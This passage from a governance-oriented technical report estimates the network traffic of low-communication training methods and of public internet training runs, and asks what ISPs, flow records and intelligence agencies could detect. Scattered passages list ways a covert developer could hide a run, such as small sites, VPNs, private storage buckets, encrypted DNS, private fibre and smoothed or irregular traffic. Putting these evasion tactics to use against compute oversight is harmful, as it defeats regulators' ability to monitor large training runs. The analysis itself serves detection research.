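Here $\Delta$ is the new pseudo-gradient, $\hat{\Delta}$ is what the replica sends, $\text{Top-}k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries of each block, $Q$ rounds them, and $\beta$, usually 0.95, makes old entries fade slowly. Suppose a weight's pseudo-gradient is 0.02 in every round and only entries above 0.07 are sent. The backlog grows to 0.039, 0.057 and then 0.074, so in the fourth round the replica sends the accumulated change. The replica subtracts the rounded value from the backlog, not the exact one, so rounding errors stay in the backlog and later rounds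 can correct them.

This error feedback seems to be the main reason that 2 bits are enough. Sarfi and colleagues also rounded every entry to 2 bits, without discarding any, in a version of DiLoCo that had error feedback but no outer momentum. The model did no worse than at full precision. The 4-bit limit in the Decoupled DiLoCo test therefore applies to plain rounding, not to compression in general. SparseLoCo also has a limit, as its loss rose from 2.70 at 2 bits to 4.79 at 1 bit.

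Adding the same compression to ordinary DiLoCo works badly. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that DiLoCo's outer momentum keeps pushing the model in the directions of the few large entries, which then dominate later updates. SparseLoCo drops the outer momentum and relies instead on the backlog, which also carries information forward from earlier rounds. To support the idea that the backlog can replace momentum, the researchers gave each replica its own momentum and repeatedly deleted the largest 25% of its entries, much as sending entries removes them from the backlog. This gave a loss of 2.761, compared with 2.760 for ordinary DiLoCo and 2.868 without outer momentum.

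In the main test, eight replicas trained a model with 512 million parameters. Conventional training reached a loss of 2.69 with 2,445 exchanges of 1.02 GB. DiLoCo, which synchronized every 15 steps, reached 2.76 with 163 exchanges of 512 MB. SparseLoCo synchronized equally often but sent only about 3% of the entries, or 17 MB per exchange, and reached 2.70. Its payload over the whole run was 2.8 GB per replica, compared with about 2.5 TB for conventional training. The choice of entries mattered, because sending the same number at random raised the loss to 2.98.

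The researchers also limited the connection between replicas to about 300 Mb/s, which they describe as common for rented machines. SparseLoCo reached DiLoCo's final loss roughly two hours sooner. The paper reports the training time but includes no traffic recording. At 300 Mb/s, a DiLoCo exchange in a ring would take about 24 seconds, while a SparseLoCo replica could collect seven 17 MB updates in about three seconds. A network monitor that adds up traffic over several minutes could easily miss such a short burst.

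### Waiting longer means sending more

The same experiments suggest that the savings from very sparse updates and very long gaps between updates don't multiply. The table shows the share of entries that gave SparseLoCo its best reported loss at each interval, again with 512 million parameters and eight replicas.

| Steps between exchanges | Best share of entries | SparseLoCo loss | DiLoCo loss | Entries sent, averaged per step |
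|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.76 | 0.21% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 2.78 | 2.81 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 25% | 2.82 | 2.87 | 0.25% |

The average number of entries sent per step hardly changes with longer gaps between exchanges, because the best model required a correspondingly larger update. An observer would see rarer but bigger bursts and a similar total. In a test with 250 steps between exchanges and twice as much training data, the best result came from sending half of all entries, or 0.2% per step, which fits this pattern. A developer can still send less by accepting a worse model. With 100 steps between exchanges, sending 3.12% of the entries instead of 25% raised the loss from 2.82 to 2.96.

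Dividing a run among more sites also lowers the model's quality. With 50 steps between exchanges, going from eight to 32 replicas raised DiLoCo's loss from 2.81 to 2.93 and SparseLoCo's best loss from 2.78 to 2.88, while the loss from conventional training stayed at 2.69. A developer who keeps every site small to avoid registration would therefore need more training to reach the same quality.

It's unclear how these limits change in larger models. The largest SparseLoCo model in the controlled comparisons had 2 billion parameters and was trained with 16 replicas. Its loss of 2.36 was slightly better than DiLoCo's 2.37. Covenant-72B was later trained with SparseLoCo at a far larger scale, but there was no equivalent, conventionally trained model to compare it with.

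*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports that long intervals between exchanges can harm training. With eight replicas and 1.5 billion parameters, DiLoCo's perplexity, another measure of prediction error, was 18.65 with 100 steps between exchanges, 22.67 with 500 and 28.17 with 1,000. Going to 1,000 steps made little difference to a model with 160 million parameters but clearly hurt one with 600 million, though the smaller model trained on different text, so size may not be the only cause. *NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap between low-communication and conventional training generally narrowed as models grew, but with intervals of only 50 and 100 steps. The two results are compatible, because large models may cope well with moderate intervals and badly with very long ones.

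### Changing partners

NoLoCo pairs replicas at random each round, and each pair makes a single exchange. The outer optimizer also pulls each replica toward its partner's weights to keep the replicas from drifting apart.

An access provider would see a site contact one other site per round, usually a different one each time. This conceals the size of the group only briefly. With 16 replicas and 20-minute rounds, a site would need about 50 rounds on average, or roughly 17 hours, to contact all 15 others. A week of the provider's records would therefore probably reveal every address in the group.

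Kolehmainen and colleagues tested the speed of NoLoCo on 32 graphics processors, each with its own copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They slowed down the network cards and ran two synchronizations. At 100 Mb/s, a training step took an average of 15.3 seconds with NoLoCo and 61.8 with DiLoCo, including the time for exchanges. At 1 Gb/s, it took 2.8 seconds with NoLoCo and 6.6 with DiLoCo. These times were measured on real hardware, whereas the paper's results for up to 1,024 accelerators come from simulation.

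Despite the fourfold speedup, an observer might see no less traffic from NoLoCo than from an efficient version of DiLoCo. Partners exchange both their pseudo-gradients and their starting weights, so each sends two payloads per round, compared with 1.94 in a ring all-reduce of 32 replicas. In the tests of model quality, NoLoCo also synchronized twice as often as DiLoCo, every 50 steps instead of every 100. The researchers explain the speedup by comparing NoLoCo with a tree-shaped all-reduce, which passes data through several levels and takes longer as the group grows.

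Those quality tests went up to 6.8 billion parameters and 16 replicas. On one standard collection of web text, NoLoCo's perplexity was 16.6, compared with 17.3 for DiLoCo and 15.7 for conventional training. Each replica in this test was split into four groups of layers, and NoLoCo sent intermediate results between the groups along a new random path at every step. If the groups were at different sites, each site's partners would change from step to step, but its traffic would be nearly continuous.

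### Transfers that last a whole round

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* lets replicas spread their data exchange over almost a whole round, compared with the five steps recommended for Streaming DiLoCo. At the end of a round, each replica applies its own update and immediately starts the next round from the result. During that next round, the replicas average their weights in the background. When it ends, each replica adds its new update to that average.

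The replicas drift further apart because each starts from slightly different weights. To limit this drift, the researchers can add a short exchange of the latest updates between random pairs of replicas, but the accelerators have to wait for it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight replicas, with 100 steps per round and no compression. The perplexities below were measured after 30 billion tokens, and the shares of time spent computing were simulated.

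| Method | Perplexity | Computing at 100 Mb/s | Computing at 200 Mb/s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conventional data parallelism | 14.85 | 1% | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
| Background averaging only | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |
| Background averaging plus pairs | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |

With background averaging alone at 200 Mb/s, the accelerators never wait, and the model is only slightly worse than with DiLoCo. The researchers calculate that a round would need about 90 steps to hide the transfer completely, so in a round of 100 steps, data would flow for roughly 90% of the time, at an average of about 180 Mb/s. A provider would see an almost constant stream instead of periodic bursts. The stream would continue throughout training, which the simulation puts at 16 weeks for a trillion tokens, compared with 29 for DiLoCo.

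Adding the pairwise exchange improves the model but interrupts the steady pattern, because each round then ends with a transfer that can't overlap with training. As a compromise, the researchers exchanged only the 43% of parameters that caused the most disagreement between replicas, which kept the accelerators computing 82% of the time at 200 Mb/s. A developer who wants steadier traffic therefore has to accept a somewhat weaker model.

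### Irregular timing

Training doesn't require a regular interval between bursts, though one would be a useful clue for outsiders. In *Not Every Sync Is Safe*, Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues (2026) let a scheduler choose when to synchronize, with gaps of 128 to 512 steps. They wanted to protect an AI service running on the same machines, because each synchronization occupied the machines for about eight seconds and slowed users' requests.

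The experiments compared the scheduler with random timing that used the same number of synchronizations. A simple scheduler that reacted to the current load did no better than random timing. A version that forecast the number of incoming requests reduced the share of late responses from 6.54% to 5.09% and beat random timing in eight of ten trials. In short runs, the exact timing within the permitted range had no noticeable effect on training loss.

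In the running example, the same limits would allow gaps of about 26 to 102 minutes, so a detector that looks for a fixed period could fail. However, the experiment is weak evidence about training between distant sites, because it used a model with 135 million parameters on a single machine with eight accelerators, and no training data crossed the internet. Irregular timing also doesn't change the size of each exchange, and the sites still take part in each exchange at the same time.

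Twelftree and colleagues moved synchronizations to quiet periods, when a large transfer would be easiest to notice. A developer trying to hide could instead synchronize while a site's other traffic is heavy, but that would slow down the site's own users. In one of the experiments on this interference, the 95th-percentile response time was 56% longer for requests that overlapped a synchronization.

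## Traffic reported from real training runs

Several groups have trained models with billions of parameters over the public internet and published how they did it. Their reports don't include recordings of the traffic, so most of the volumes and rates below are rough estimates calculated from the published model sizes, compression settings and timings. The teams ran their projects openly and had no reason to make the traffic hard to recognize.

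The early runs used small models. Jaghouar and colleagues' 2024 test across four sites used a model with 1.1 billion parameters, so each site had to send only about 3.3 GB every 500 steps. Later runs used models up to 66 times larger.

### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in October and November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run with up to 14 machines in up to eight data centers across North America, Europe and Asia. Each machine had eight graphics processors and held a full copy of the model. It took 100 inner steps over about 38 minutes, then averaged its pseudo-gradient with those of the other machines around a ring. The machines sent every number as 8 bits but added them at 32-bit precision.

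At 8 bits per parameter, one update is 10 GB, so each machine in a ring of 14 replicas sends and receives about 18.6 GB per round. The table combines this volume with the median exchange times from the report.

| Location of the machines | Median exchange time | Rate during the exchange | Mean rate over the round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 103 s | 1.4 Gb/s | 62 Mb/s |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 390 Mb/s | 56 Mb/s |
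| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 s | 320 Mb/s | 54 Mb/s |

The rates assume 14 replicas in every row. With four, as at the start of the run, the figures for the United States would be about 1.2 Gb/s during bursts and 50 Mb/s on average. Longer distances made the bursts slower and longer but hardly changed the mean rate, because the volume of data stayed the same and computation took up most of each round.

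Sources give different exchange times. The report's introduction gives 1 to 7 minutes, and a later passage gives about 2 minutes within the United States and 10 minutes worldwide. Lidin and colleagues cite an average of 8.3 minutes, which is plausible because some worldwide exchanges took up to twice the median of 7.8 minutes. The medians in the table are the best basis, since they match the report's figures for the share of time spent computing. The report's claim that communication took 2–10% of the time doesn't fit its own table, which implies 17% for the worldwide setup. These differences barely affect the mean rate, which stays between 52 and 55 Mb/s for any exchange time from 7 to 10 minutes.

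The real schedule was less regular than these figures suggest. The final phase of training began at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, so the whole run had roughly 93,000 steps and 930 exchanges. That averages one exchange every 65 minutes over 42 days, compared with the 40 to 46 minutes expected from the timings. Interruptions explain at least part of the difference. The machines repeated an exchange if one of them failed during it, and the team once went back to a saved copy of the model after losing four of 12 machines at once.

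New machines also interrupted the schedule. Every few days, a new machine downloaded the model and the optimizer's state directly from another, which took 30 to 60 minutes. All the other machines paused during the download, because Jaghouar and colleagues had seen small spikes in the loss when training continued. At 32-bit precision, the weights and the inner optimizer's state would total 120 GB, so the transfer would have run at about 270 to 530 Mb/s. An agency watching all the sites would have seen one long one-way transfer while the usual exchanges stopped everywhere else.

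The software also produced traffic between exchanges. Every two seconds, each machine sent a short signal to a central server to show it was still running, and the group dropped any machine that was silent for six seconds. A background program continuously measured connection speeds between machines so that it could arrange the ring to avoid the slowest connections. A provider could therefore have seen a machine contact many of the others, even though it exchanged updates with only two neighbors at a time. The order of the ring could also change when connections slowed or machines left.

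All of this traffic went through a virtual private network (VPN) run by Tailscale. Some connections passed through Tailscale's infrastructure, so a provider may have seen Tailscale's address instead of another training site's. The VPN also slowed the run, particularly between continents. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that direct connections over public addresses would work better, and they began writing new communication software for later runs. A developer who uses a VPN to hide the sites' addresses may have to accept slower exchanges.

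Because 14 machines shared at most eight data centers, some sites held more than one machine. If those machines were neighbors in the ring, the data they exchanged stayed inside the data center, and the site's internet line would have carried only as much traffic as it would for a single machine.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026, had a model seven times larger and exchanged updates differently. Up to 20 replicas contributed to each round, each on a machine with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. They computed for a fixed 20 minutes, taking 30 inner steps. Each participant then uploaded its compressed update to its own folder, called a bucket, on Cloudflare's R2 storage service. A program called the validator scored the updates and chose which to use, and every participant downloaded the chosen updates from the other buckets.

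Lidin and colleagues report that communication takes an average of 70 seconds per round, assuming that no participant uploads faster than 110 Mb/s or downloads faster than 500 Mb/s. The compression settings imply an update of 1.99 GB, which is inconsistent with those figures because it would take about 145 seconds to upload at 110 Mb/s.

| | One upload | 19 downloads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Size implied by the compression settings | 1.99 GB | 37.8 GB |
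| Time needed at the stated speed | 145 s | 605 s |
| Most data that fits into 70 s at that speed | 0.96 GB | 4.4 GB |

The gap is even larger than the table shows, because the 70 seconds also include compressing the updates, adding them up and applying the result. The number of participants explains only a little of the gap. An average of 16.9 replicas contributed to each round, and downloading updates from the other 15.9 would still take more than eight minutes.

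More efficient encoding wouldn't close the gap either. Sarfi and colleagues describe a method for recording the positions of the selected entries that comes close to the theoretical limit with negligible overhead. Even at that limit, an update would be 1.33 GB and take 97 seconds to upload.

The two papers also describe the 70 seconds differently. Lidin and colleagues present the speeds as an assumed limit. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Sarfi and colleagues say they measured the 70 seconds in a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, and that the test machine never exceeded those speeds. Treating the speeds as observed rather than assumed makes a faster connection even less likely. Neither the appendices to the Covenant report nor Sarfi and colleagues' appendix on deployment explains the difference.

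The same mismatch appears in a smaller run, which trained a model with 8 billion parameters using 15 replicas. Both papers report 12 seconds of communication for this run, and Lidin and colleagues give the same speed limits. At those speeds, an upload would take 16 seconds and the downloads 49 if the run used the same compression. A misprint in a single number therefore probably doesn't explain the mismatch.

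What an observer would have seen depends on which figure is wrong:

- If the size and the time are right, participants downloaded at more than 4 Gb/s for about a minute.
- If the size and the speed are right, the downloads lasted about ten minutes.
- If the speed and the time are right, each participant downloaded at most 4.4 GB per round.

With rounds of about 21 minutes, the mean download rate would be 238 Mb/s in the first case and at most 28 Mb/s in the last. The upload rate is less uncertain, at about 6 to 13 Mb/s. Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs, but its reported traffic could be wrong by a factor of nearly nine. A recording of the traffic on one participant's internet line would show the actual rates.

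Other features of the run don't depend on these numbers. Because the computing period was fixed, the exchanges should have recurred about every 21 minutes at all sites, much more regularly than in INTELLECT-1. The run lasted about 6,190 rounds, or roughly three months at that pace. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates per round, but the validator accepted updates from only 16.9. Counting active addresses would therefore have overestimated the number of contributing replicas. The addresses also changed over time, since at least 70 different participants contributed during the run. Training text added only about 47 MB per round to each replica's downloads.

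### Runs without long pauses

Consilience, a Psyche Foundation project, trained a 40-billion-parameter model over the internet using an approved group of participants. It used a method called DeMo, according to Lidin and colleagues, who tested a version of the model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. DeMo compresses updates heavily but exchanges them at every training step, so the traffic has no 20- or 38-minute gaps.

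Lidin and colleagues give no traffic figures for Consilience, but Sarfi and colleagues included DeMo in their main test, which used a 512-million-parameter model. At its most compressed setting, DeMo sent 10 MB per step over 2,445 steps, or about 24 GB per replica, nearly nine times SparseLoCo's total. Consilience may have used different DeMo settings, so these volumes can't simply be scaled up to its size.

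The company Pluralis split a single model between volunteers' machines in a run called Node-0. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that 303 active participants trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model for just over three weeks. Many had connections slower than 100 Mb/s. Pluralis divided the model into stages, each containing some of its layers, and several machines worked on each stage.

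In Snewin's example, the intermediate results for one text of about 4,000 tokens take up 67 MB. Sending them from one stage to the next at 100 Mb/s would take about five seconds, and one pass through 32 layers on separate machines would take nearly three minutes. Pluralis's hundredfold compression, which represents the results with far fewer numbers, reduced the time per transfer to about 0.05 seconds.

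The run processed 36 billion tokens, an average of nearly 20,000 per second. Without compression, a model width of 4,096 and 32-bit numbers would have meant about 2.6 Gb/s in each direction across each boundary between stages. Compression would have lowered this to about 26 Mb/s, shared among all the machines in a stage. Each participant's share would be a modest but nearly continuous stream.

Machines in the same stage also had to average their gradients. For this, Pluralis used PowerSGD, which replaces a large table of numbers with two narrow ones whose product approximates it. In Snewin's example, this reduced the gradient for one layer from 800 MB to 12.5 MB. A machine joining the run had to start by downloading the 2.4 GB of weights and optimizer state for its layer, which would take four minutes on an 80 Mb/s line.

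The group was much less stable than in a planned company run. Machines often dropped out during an exchange, and sometimes a machine could average with only 10% of its partners. Pluralis let training continue after such failures and averaged a small share of the weights every five steps to keep the model copies from drifting apart. Participants' connections would therefore have changed often, without the shared schedule that might reveal a run like Covenant-72B.

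### INTELLECT-2

Reinforcement learning produces very different traffic. A model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 32 billion parameters this way, with volunteers' machines generating the answers and a central cluster updating the weights. The volunteers' machines downloaded new weights and uploaded text, but never sent gradients.

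Each new version of the weights was 62 GB and took 14 minutes on average to reach all the machines, a rate of about 590 Mb/s per machine. A training step took 21 to 22 minutes. If every step produced a new version, a machine that downloaded all of them would have received data about two-thirds of the time. Its mean rate, including idle time, would have been about 375 Mb/s, seven times that of a machine in INTELLECT-1.

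Each machine sent far less than it received. A step used 4,096 answers, and the team capped sequences at about 32,000 tokens. Even if every answer had been that long, the text for one step would have totaled about 0.5 GB across all machines, at four bytes per token. Discarded answers and the data that the team used to check the volunteers' work would add to this, but uploads would still have been much smaller than downloads.

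The volunteers' machines still did most of the computation. Generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, and Jaghouar and colleagues expect the ratio to grow as models learn harder tasks. Most of the hardware in a reinforcement learning run could therefore be at sites that upload very little. A provider looking for large uploads would miss these sites and might find only the cluster that sends out the weights.

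The schedule could also be irregular. The machines worked with weights that were at least two steps old, and in tests with a smaller model, delays of up to four steps did no visible harm, so the downloads don't have to finish at the same time at every site.

### Who was at the other end

The table compares the traffic that one participating machine's internet provider would have seen. The figures for INTELLECT-1 assume 14 replicas spread around the world.

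| Run | Sent / received per round | Mean rate out / in | Main addresses contacted |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 18.6 / 18.6 GB | 54 / 54 Mb/s | Other machines, or Tailscale |
| Covenant-72B | 1–2 / 4–38 GB | 6–13 / 28–238 Mb/s | Cloudflare |
| Node-0 | Nearly continuous | Share of about 26 Mb/s per boundary | Pluralis's coordinating machines and others in the same stage |
| INTELLECT-2 | Little / 62 GB | Little / 375 Mb/s | Relay servers |

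INTELLECT-1 is the only one of these runs in which training sites mainly exchanged large updates directly with one another. In Node-0, computers called trainers passed the intermediate results from stage to stage. The trainers needed no graphics processors, but they would have carried the traffic for every boundary between stages. If each of 32 layers was a separate stage, as in Snewin's example, the trainers together would have handled about 1.7 Gb/s in each direction. Participants contacted each other only to average gradients and copy weights. They found one another through a distributed hash table, a directory that the machines in a network maintain jointly.

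In INTELLECT-2, a network of relay servers sent the weights to the volunteers' machines. The relays split each version into pieces, so machines could start downloading before the relays had received the whole file. Each machine chose relays at random, with a preference for fast and reliable ones, which spread its downloads over several addresses. The relays accepted connections only from machines currently taking part, so whoever ran the relays had a list of those machines.

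Covenant-72B needed no direct connections between participants. According to Templar's *checkpoint one*, a post from the project behind the run, participants joined by creating a storage bucket and publishing its location and a read key on a blockchain. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a similar arrangement for reinforcement learning on Apple computers. The trainer writes new weights to a Cloudflare R2 bucket, the Macs read them, and the answers return the same way. All connections are outgoing HTTPS requests, the kind that web browsers make.

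The teams chose these designs for practical reasons. Machines that only make outgoing requests don't have to accept connections from strangers. Jaghouar and colleagues decided against direct transfers between volunteers partly because participants would have learned each other's addresses and could have attacked one another. These designs also hide the group from access providers. A provider that serves one Covenant-72B participant sees large downloads from Cloudflare, which also delivers data for many ordinary websites.

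Cloudflare could have found the group from its access logs, without reading the updates, because all the participants downloaded from the same buckets every 21 minutes. In this run, anyone could have found the buckets on the blockchain. A covert developer would keep the list of buckets private and could spread them over several storage companies so that no single company saw the whole pattern.

### Private fibre between company data centers

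These public runs used little hardware at each site. In July 2026, Sarfi and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest deployment of its kind reported to date. It had 20 participants with eight processors each, or 160 in total. Sites with much more hardware would produce correspondingly more traffic, unless they also processed more tokens between exchanges.

A large company may not need the public internet for this traffic. It can lay its own fiber between data centers, or lease unused strands from a telecommunications company and attach its own equipment. Access providers and internet exchanges would then carry none of the data. The telecommunications company would know where the leased strands run, but it wouldn't operate the equipment that counts packets.

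Google's test with a 12-billion-parameter model in four regions of the United States may have used the company's own links between data centers, but the paper doesn't report which route the traffic took. If the test used those links, even a perfect search of public providers' records would have missed the traffic.

Private fibre also makes low-communication methods less necessary. Conventional training in the running example needs about 175 Gb/s per site, which dedicated fibre could carry but INTELLECT-1's links of 0.5 to 4 Gb/s could not. With private fibre, the developer could synchronize at every step and avoid the loss in model quality that comes with long intervals between synchronizations. But it would depend on a few fixed routes, and building or leasing them leaves contracts and construction permits that investigators could look for.

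## What network operators and intelligence agencies record

Internet operators generally don't store the data they carry, because there is far too much of it. Their routers summarize it in flow records, which, like an itemized phone bill, list which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much, but not the content. Operators use these records to plan capacity, bill customers and spot attacks. *SENSOR* (2025), a paper on an open-source monitoring system, cites a finding that flow monitoring produces about one two-thousandth as much data as recording every packet.

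### What a flow record contains

Cisco introduced flow records under the name NetFlow, and the IETF later standardized a version called IPFIX. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass one point in the network during a certain period and share certain properties. Traditionally, these are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol. Ports are numbers that help a computer tell its connections apart. A typical record also gives the number of packets and bytes and the times of the first and last packet.

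A traditional flow covers only one direction, so a two-way exchange produces two records. This helps an observer distinguish a site in a ring, which sends as much as it receives, from one using a shared store, which mostly downloads.

Routers use two timers to decide when to close a record. The inactive timer closes it after a period without packets, and the active timer closes the record of a long connection that is still in use. Andrisoft's *Configuring Flow Export*, a guide from a maker of monitoring software, recommends 15 to 30 seconds for the inactive timer and 60 seconds for the active one. A sample router configuration from FastNetMon, which makes similar software, sets both to 30 seconds. A blog post by emmanueltoko gives Cisco's default active timer as 30 minutes, so some routers may report much less often.

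With the recommended settings, DiLoCo's rounds would be easy to recognize in the records. The example's 4-bit ring sends data for 53 seconds every 20 minutes on a 10 Gb/s line. Even if the sites kept their connections open between rounds, the inactive timer would close the record soon after each burst, so each round would have its own start time and size. Decoupled DiLoCo sends a fragment at every step, or every 12 seconds in the example, so its pauses are too short to trigger the 15-second inactive timer. The active timer would cut the stream into one-minute pieces of similar size, which would hide the rounds.

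### What sampling keeps and what it loses

Early routers counted every packet, but *SENSOR* explains that traffic became too fast for them to process each one. Many routers now examine only one packet in $N$ and estimate the totals from that sample. *Measurement-based Resource Allocation and Control in Data Centers* (2024) describes two common systems. Sampled NetFlow builds flow records from the selected packets. sFlow forwards the header of each selected packet to a central collector, along with the time and the sampling rate.

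Cloudflare's *Recommended sampling rate* advises customers with little traffic to record between one packet in 100 and one in 500, and those with heavy traffic between one in 2,000 and one in 4,000. Team Cymru, a company that sells access to flow data, gives a rate of about one in 10,000.

If a transfer of $V$ bytes uses packets of $s$ bytes, the expected number of recorded packets $n$ and the typical relative error of the estimated volume are

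$$n = \frac{V}{sN}, \qquad \text{relative error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The error formula assumes random sampling, and about two-thirds of estimates fall within the margin it gives. A 2 GB burst, roughly one upload in Covenant-72B, takes about 1.4 million packets of 1,400 bytes. If the router samples one packet in 1,000, it records about 1,400 of them, enough to estimate the volume to within about 3%. The table compares this burst with a steady stream of 1 Mb/s, which a volunteer in a run like Node-0 might produce.

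| Sampling rate | Packets recorded from a 2 GB burst | Typical error for the burst | Packets recorded per minute at 1 Mb/s | Packets recorded per day at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 14,286 | 0.8% | 54 | 77,143 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,429 | 2.6% | 5.4 | 7,714 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 357 | 5.3% | 1.3 | 1,929 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 143 | 8.4% | 0.5 | 771 |

Even the coarsest sampling would reveal the burst. Spreading the traffic out into the small stream would hide its short-term pattern, but not its total. With one packet in 1,000 sampled, the estimate for a single minute of the stream would typically be off by 43%. With one in 10,000, more than half of all minutes would contain no recorded packet. Over a day, the error falls to about 1% and 4% respectively.

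Sampling also distorts the records of slow connections. If a router samples one packet in 1,000, it records a packet from a connection slower than about 0.75 Mb/s only every 15 seconds or more on average. The inactive timer often runs out during these gaps, so the router splits a continuous transfer into several records, which makes it look intermittent.

If a router randomly samples one in 1,000 packets, the chance that it records two particular neighboring packets is one in a million. In the 2 GB burst, it would record neighboring packets only once or twice, so an observer could not reconstruct the order of packet sizes or the gaps between packets. Some classifiers in laboratory studies rely on these details.

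Sampling also hides the timing of short control messages. Each INTELLECT-1 machine sends a signal to the central server every two seconds, or 43,200 times a day. If each signal fit in one packet, a router sampling one in 1,000 packets would record about 43 a day, at irregular intervals averaging 33 minutes. The operator would know that the machine was in regular contact with the server, but couldn't tell that the signals were two seconds apart.

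Following a long list of addresses in this way doesn't require special equipment. *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services* (2026), which studies whether flow records can expose the location of hidden websites, tested a Juniper router with a list price of about $40,000 on recorded internet traffic averaging 636,000 packets per second. The router sampled one packet in 1,000 and counted the packets for up to 100,000 chosen addresses every minute, without dropping any traffic. An operator with a list of suspicious addresses could probably watch all of them with routers it already owns. The test didn't cover how the operator would draw up the list.

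### What addresses, lookups and greetings add

Regional internet registries publish which organization holds each block of IP addresses. An investigator can use these entries to tell a cloud company's addresses from those of a home internet provider or a university. But the entry often names only the company that supplied the connection. That company has to match the address to a customer, and if several customers share one address, it also needs the port and the exact time.

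Some addresses reveal little even with the supplier's help. Team Cymru says that 44% of the million most popular websites use content delivery networks, which serve many sites from shared addresses, and that flow records can't distinguish between those sites. The company had reason to stress this limit because it was defending its product against privacy complaints, but the limit still applies to Covenant-72B, whose participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare.

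Computers usually find each other by looking up a name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical address. Access providers often run the server that answers these lookups and can log them. The name of a storage service or software repository, for example, could suggest what a machine does. A covert developer can avoid leaving this evidence by encrypting lookups and sending them to another company's server, or by giving each site a fixed list of addresses.

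An encrypted connection also begins with a greeting in which the software lists the encryption methods it supports. Different programs send different lists, so the greeting can help an observer recognize the software. Identical greetings from machines in several countries would be a reason to look more closely, though they may show only that the machines use the same common software library. Sampled records rarely include greetings, because a router that records one packet in 1,000 would miss any particular greeting packet 99.9% of the time. To collect greetings, an operator has to inspect every new connection.

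### How long the records last

The IPFIX standard specifies how routers format and send flow records, but not how long operators keep them. Storage costs limit retention. According to a procurement record quoted in 404 Media's *U.S. Counterintel Buys Access to the Backbone of the Internet*, Team Cymru's product adds at least 100 billion records a day. At an assumed 50 bytes each, that would be about 5 TB a day, or 450 TB for three months. Citizen Lab, which investigates spyware, used three months of the company's data in one case, according to an article quoted on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2021).

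If a run is still under way, even a week of records would cover 504 rounds in the example, which is plenty to establish a pattern. An investigator who learns of a run after it has ended would need records kept for much longer, since Covenant-72B lasted about three months.

### Combining partial views

An access provider may have unsampled records of its own customers' lines, but backbone operators and internet exchanges usually have only samples. What a backbone operator can learn from samples depends heavily on how the sites exchange updates. Suppose it carries the traffic between one in five pairs of sites. If the 16 sites in the example form a ring, the operator would see about three of the 16 connections, probably too few to recognize a group. If every site instead exchanges data with every other, the operator would see about 24 of the 120 connections. About 3% of sites would have no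 visible connection, so the operator would probably have records of 15 or all 16. Each connection would carry about 4.4 GB per round, which would leave about 3,100 recorded packets if the operator samples one in 1,000. Real routes are less evenly spread, and an operator may carry nearly all of one site's traffic and none of another's.

Total traffic figures from an internet exchange would be useless for finding the run. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) cites peaks of tens of terabits per second at individual exchanges. The 16 sites in the 4-bit ring together send an average of about 7 Gb/s, less than 0.1% of such a peak. To find the run, the exchange would have to analyze its flow records, which outside researchers can usually get only if the operator agrees.

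### Bulk interception

Intelligence agencies have collected traffic from backbone cables on a large scale, but the most detailed public evidence is old. GCHQ (2012), Britain's signals intelligence agency, described a program named Tempora in an internal document that became public in 2014. Tempora copied traffic from fiber-optic cables. It stored full communications for three working days and metadata, such as addresses and times, for 30 days. In 2012, analysts could search data from 46 links of 10 Gb/s each.

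The system kept broad categories such as web, email, chat and virtual private network traffic, and deliberately discarded what GCHQ called "high-volume, low value traffic", such as peer-to-peer downloads. The document adds that "this" usually amounts to about 30% of the traffic on a link, but doesn't make clear whether "this" is the traffic kept or the traffic discarded. The Guardian, as quoted in Open Rights Group's *Tempora*, took it as the traffic discarded, while Channel 4's *Does GCHQ really only use ‘a fraction’ of its data?* took it as the traffic kept.

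Either way, training traffic would have been an obvious candidate for removal, because storing three days of it from the 4-bit ring would take about 226 TB, all of it encrypted. But Tempora kept virtual private network traffic, so if the sites were connected that way, the outcome would have depended on how the filter recognized unwanted traffic. The document predates low-communication training by more than a decade, and GCHQ may have changed the rule since.

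An agency that discarded the content of traffic could still search for training runs almost as well if it kept the endpoints, times and volumes. Slides by GCHQ (2012) describe a separate store that received about 50 billion events a day from more than 250 links and usually kept them for six months. About a third of the events were web visits, and another third recorded the presence of identifiers used to detect targets. These categories reflect an interest in what people do online, and the slides list no category for large transfers between machines.

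Intelligence agencies have nevertheless used this data to find unknown parties by their behavior. According to The Register's *How British spies really spy* (2015), GCHQ told David Anderson, who reviewed Britain's surveillance powers, that bulk interception contributed to about 55% of its intelligence reports. GCHQ said it used bulk interception mainly to find patterns, including ones that led to people it hadn't known about. An agency could look for training traffic the same way, but it would first need a pattern that separates training from other large transfers.

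### The trade in flow data

Government agencies can also buy flow data. Vice reported that Team Cymru obtains it from internet providers in exchange for information about security threats, and that the providers' customers had probably not given informed consent. Team Cymru (2026) claims more than 700 partnerships with providers. Its main product lets analysts search for the addresses that have communicated with a given server, and the company advertises both live and historical data in *NetFlow Intelligence*.

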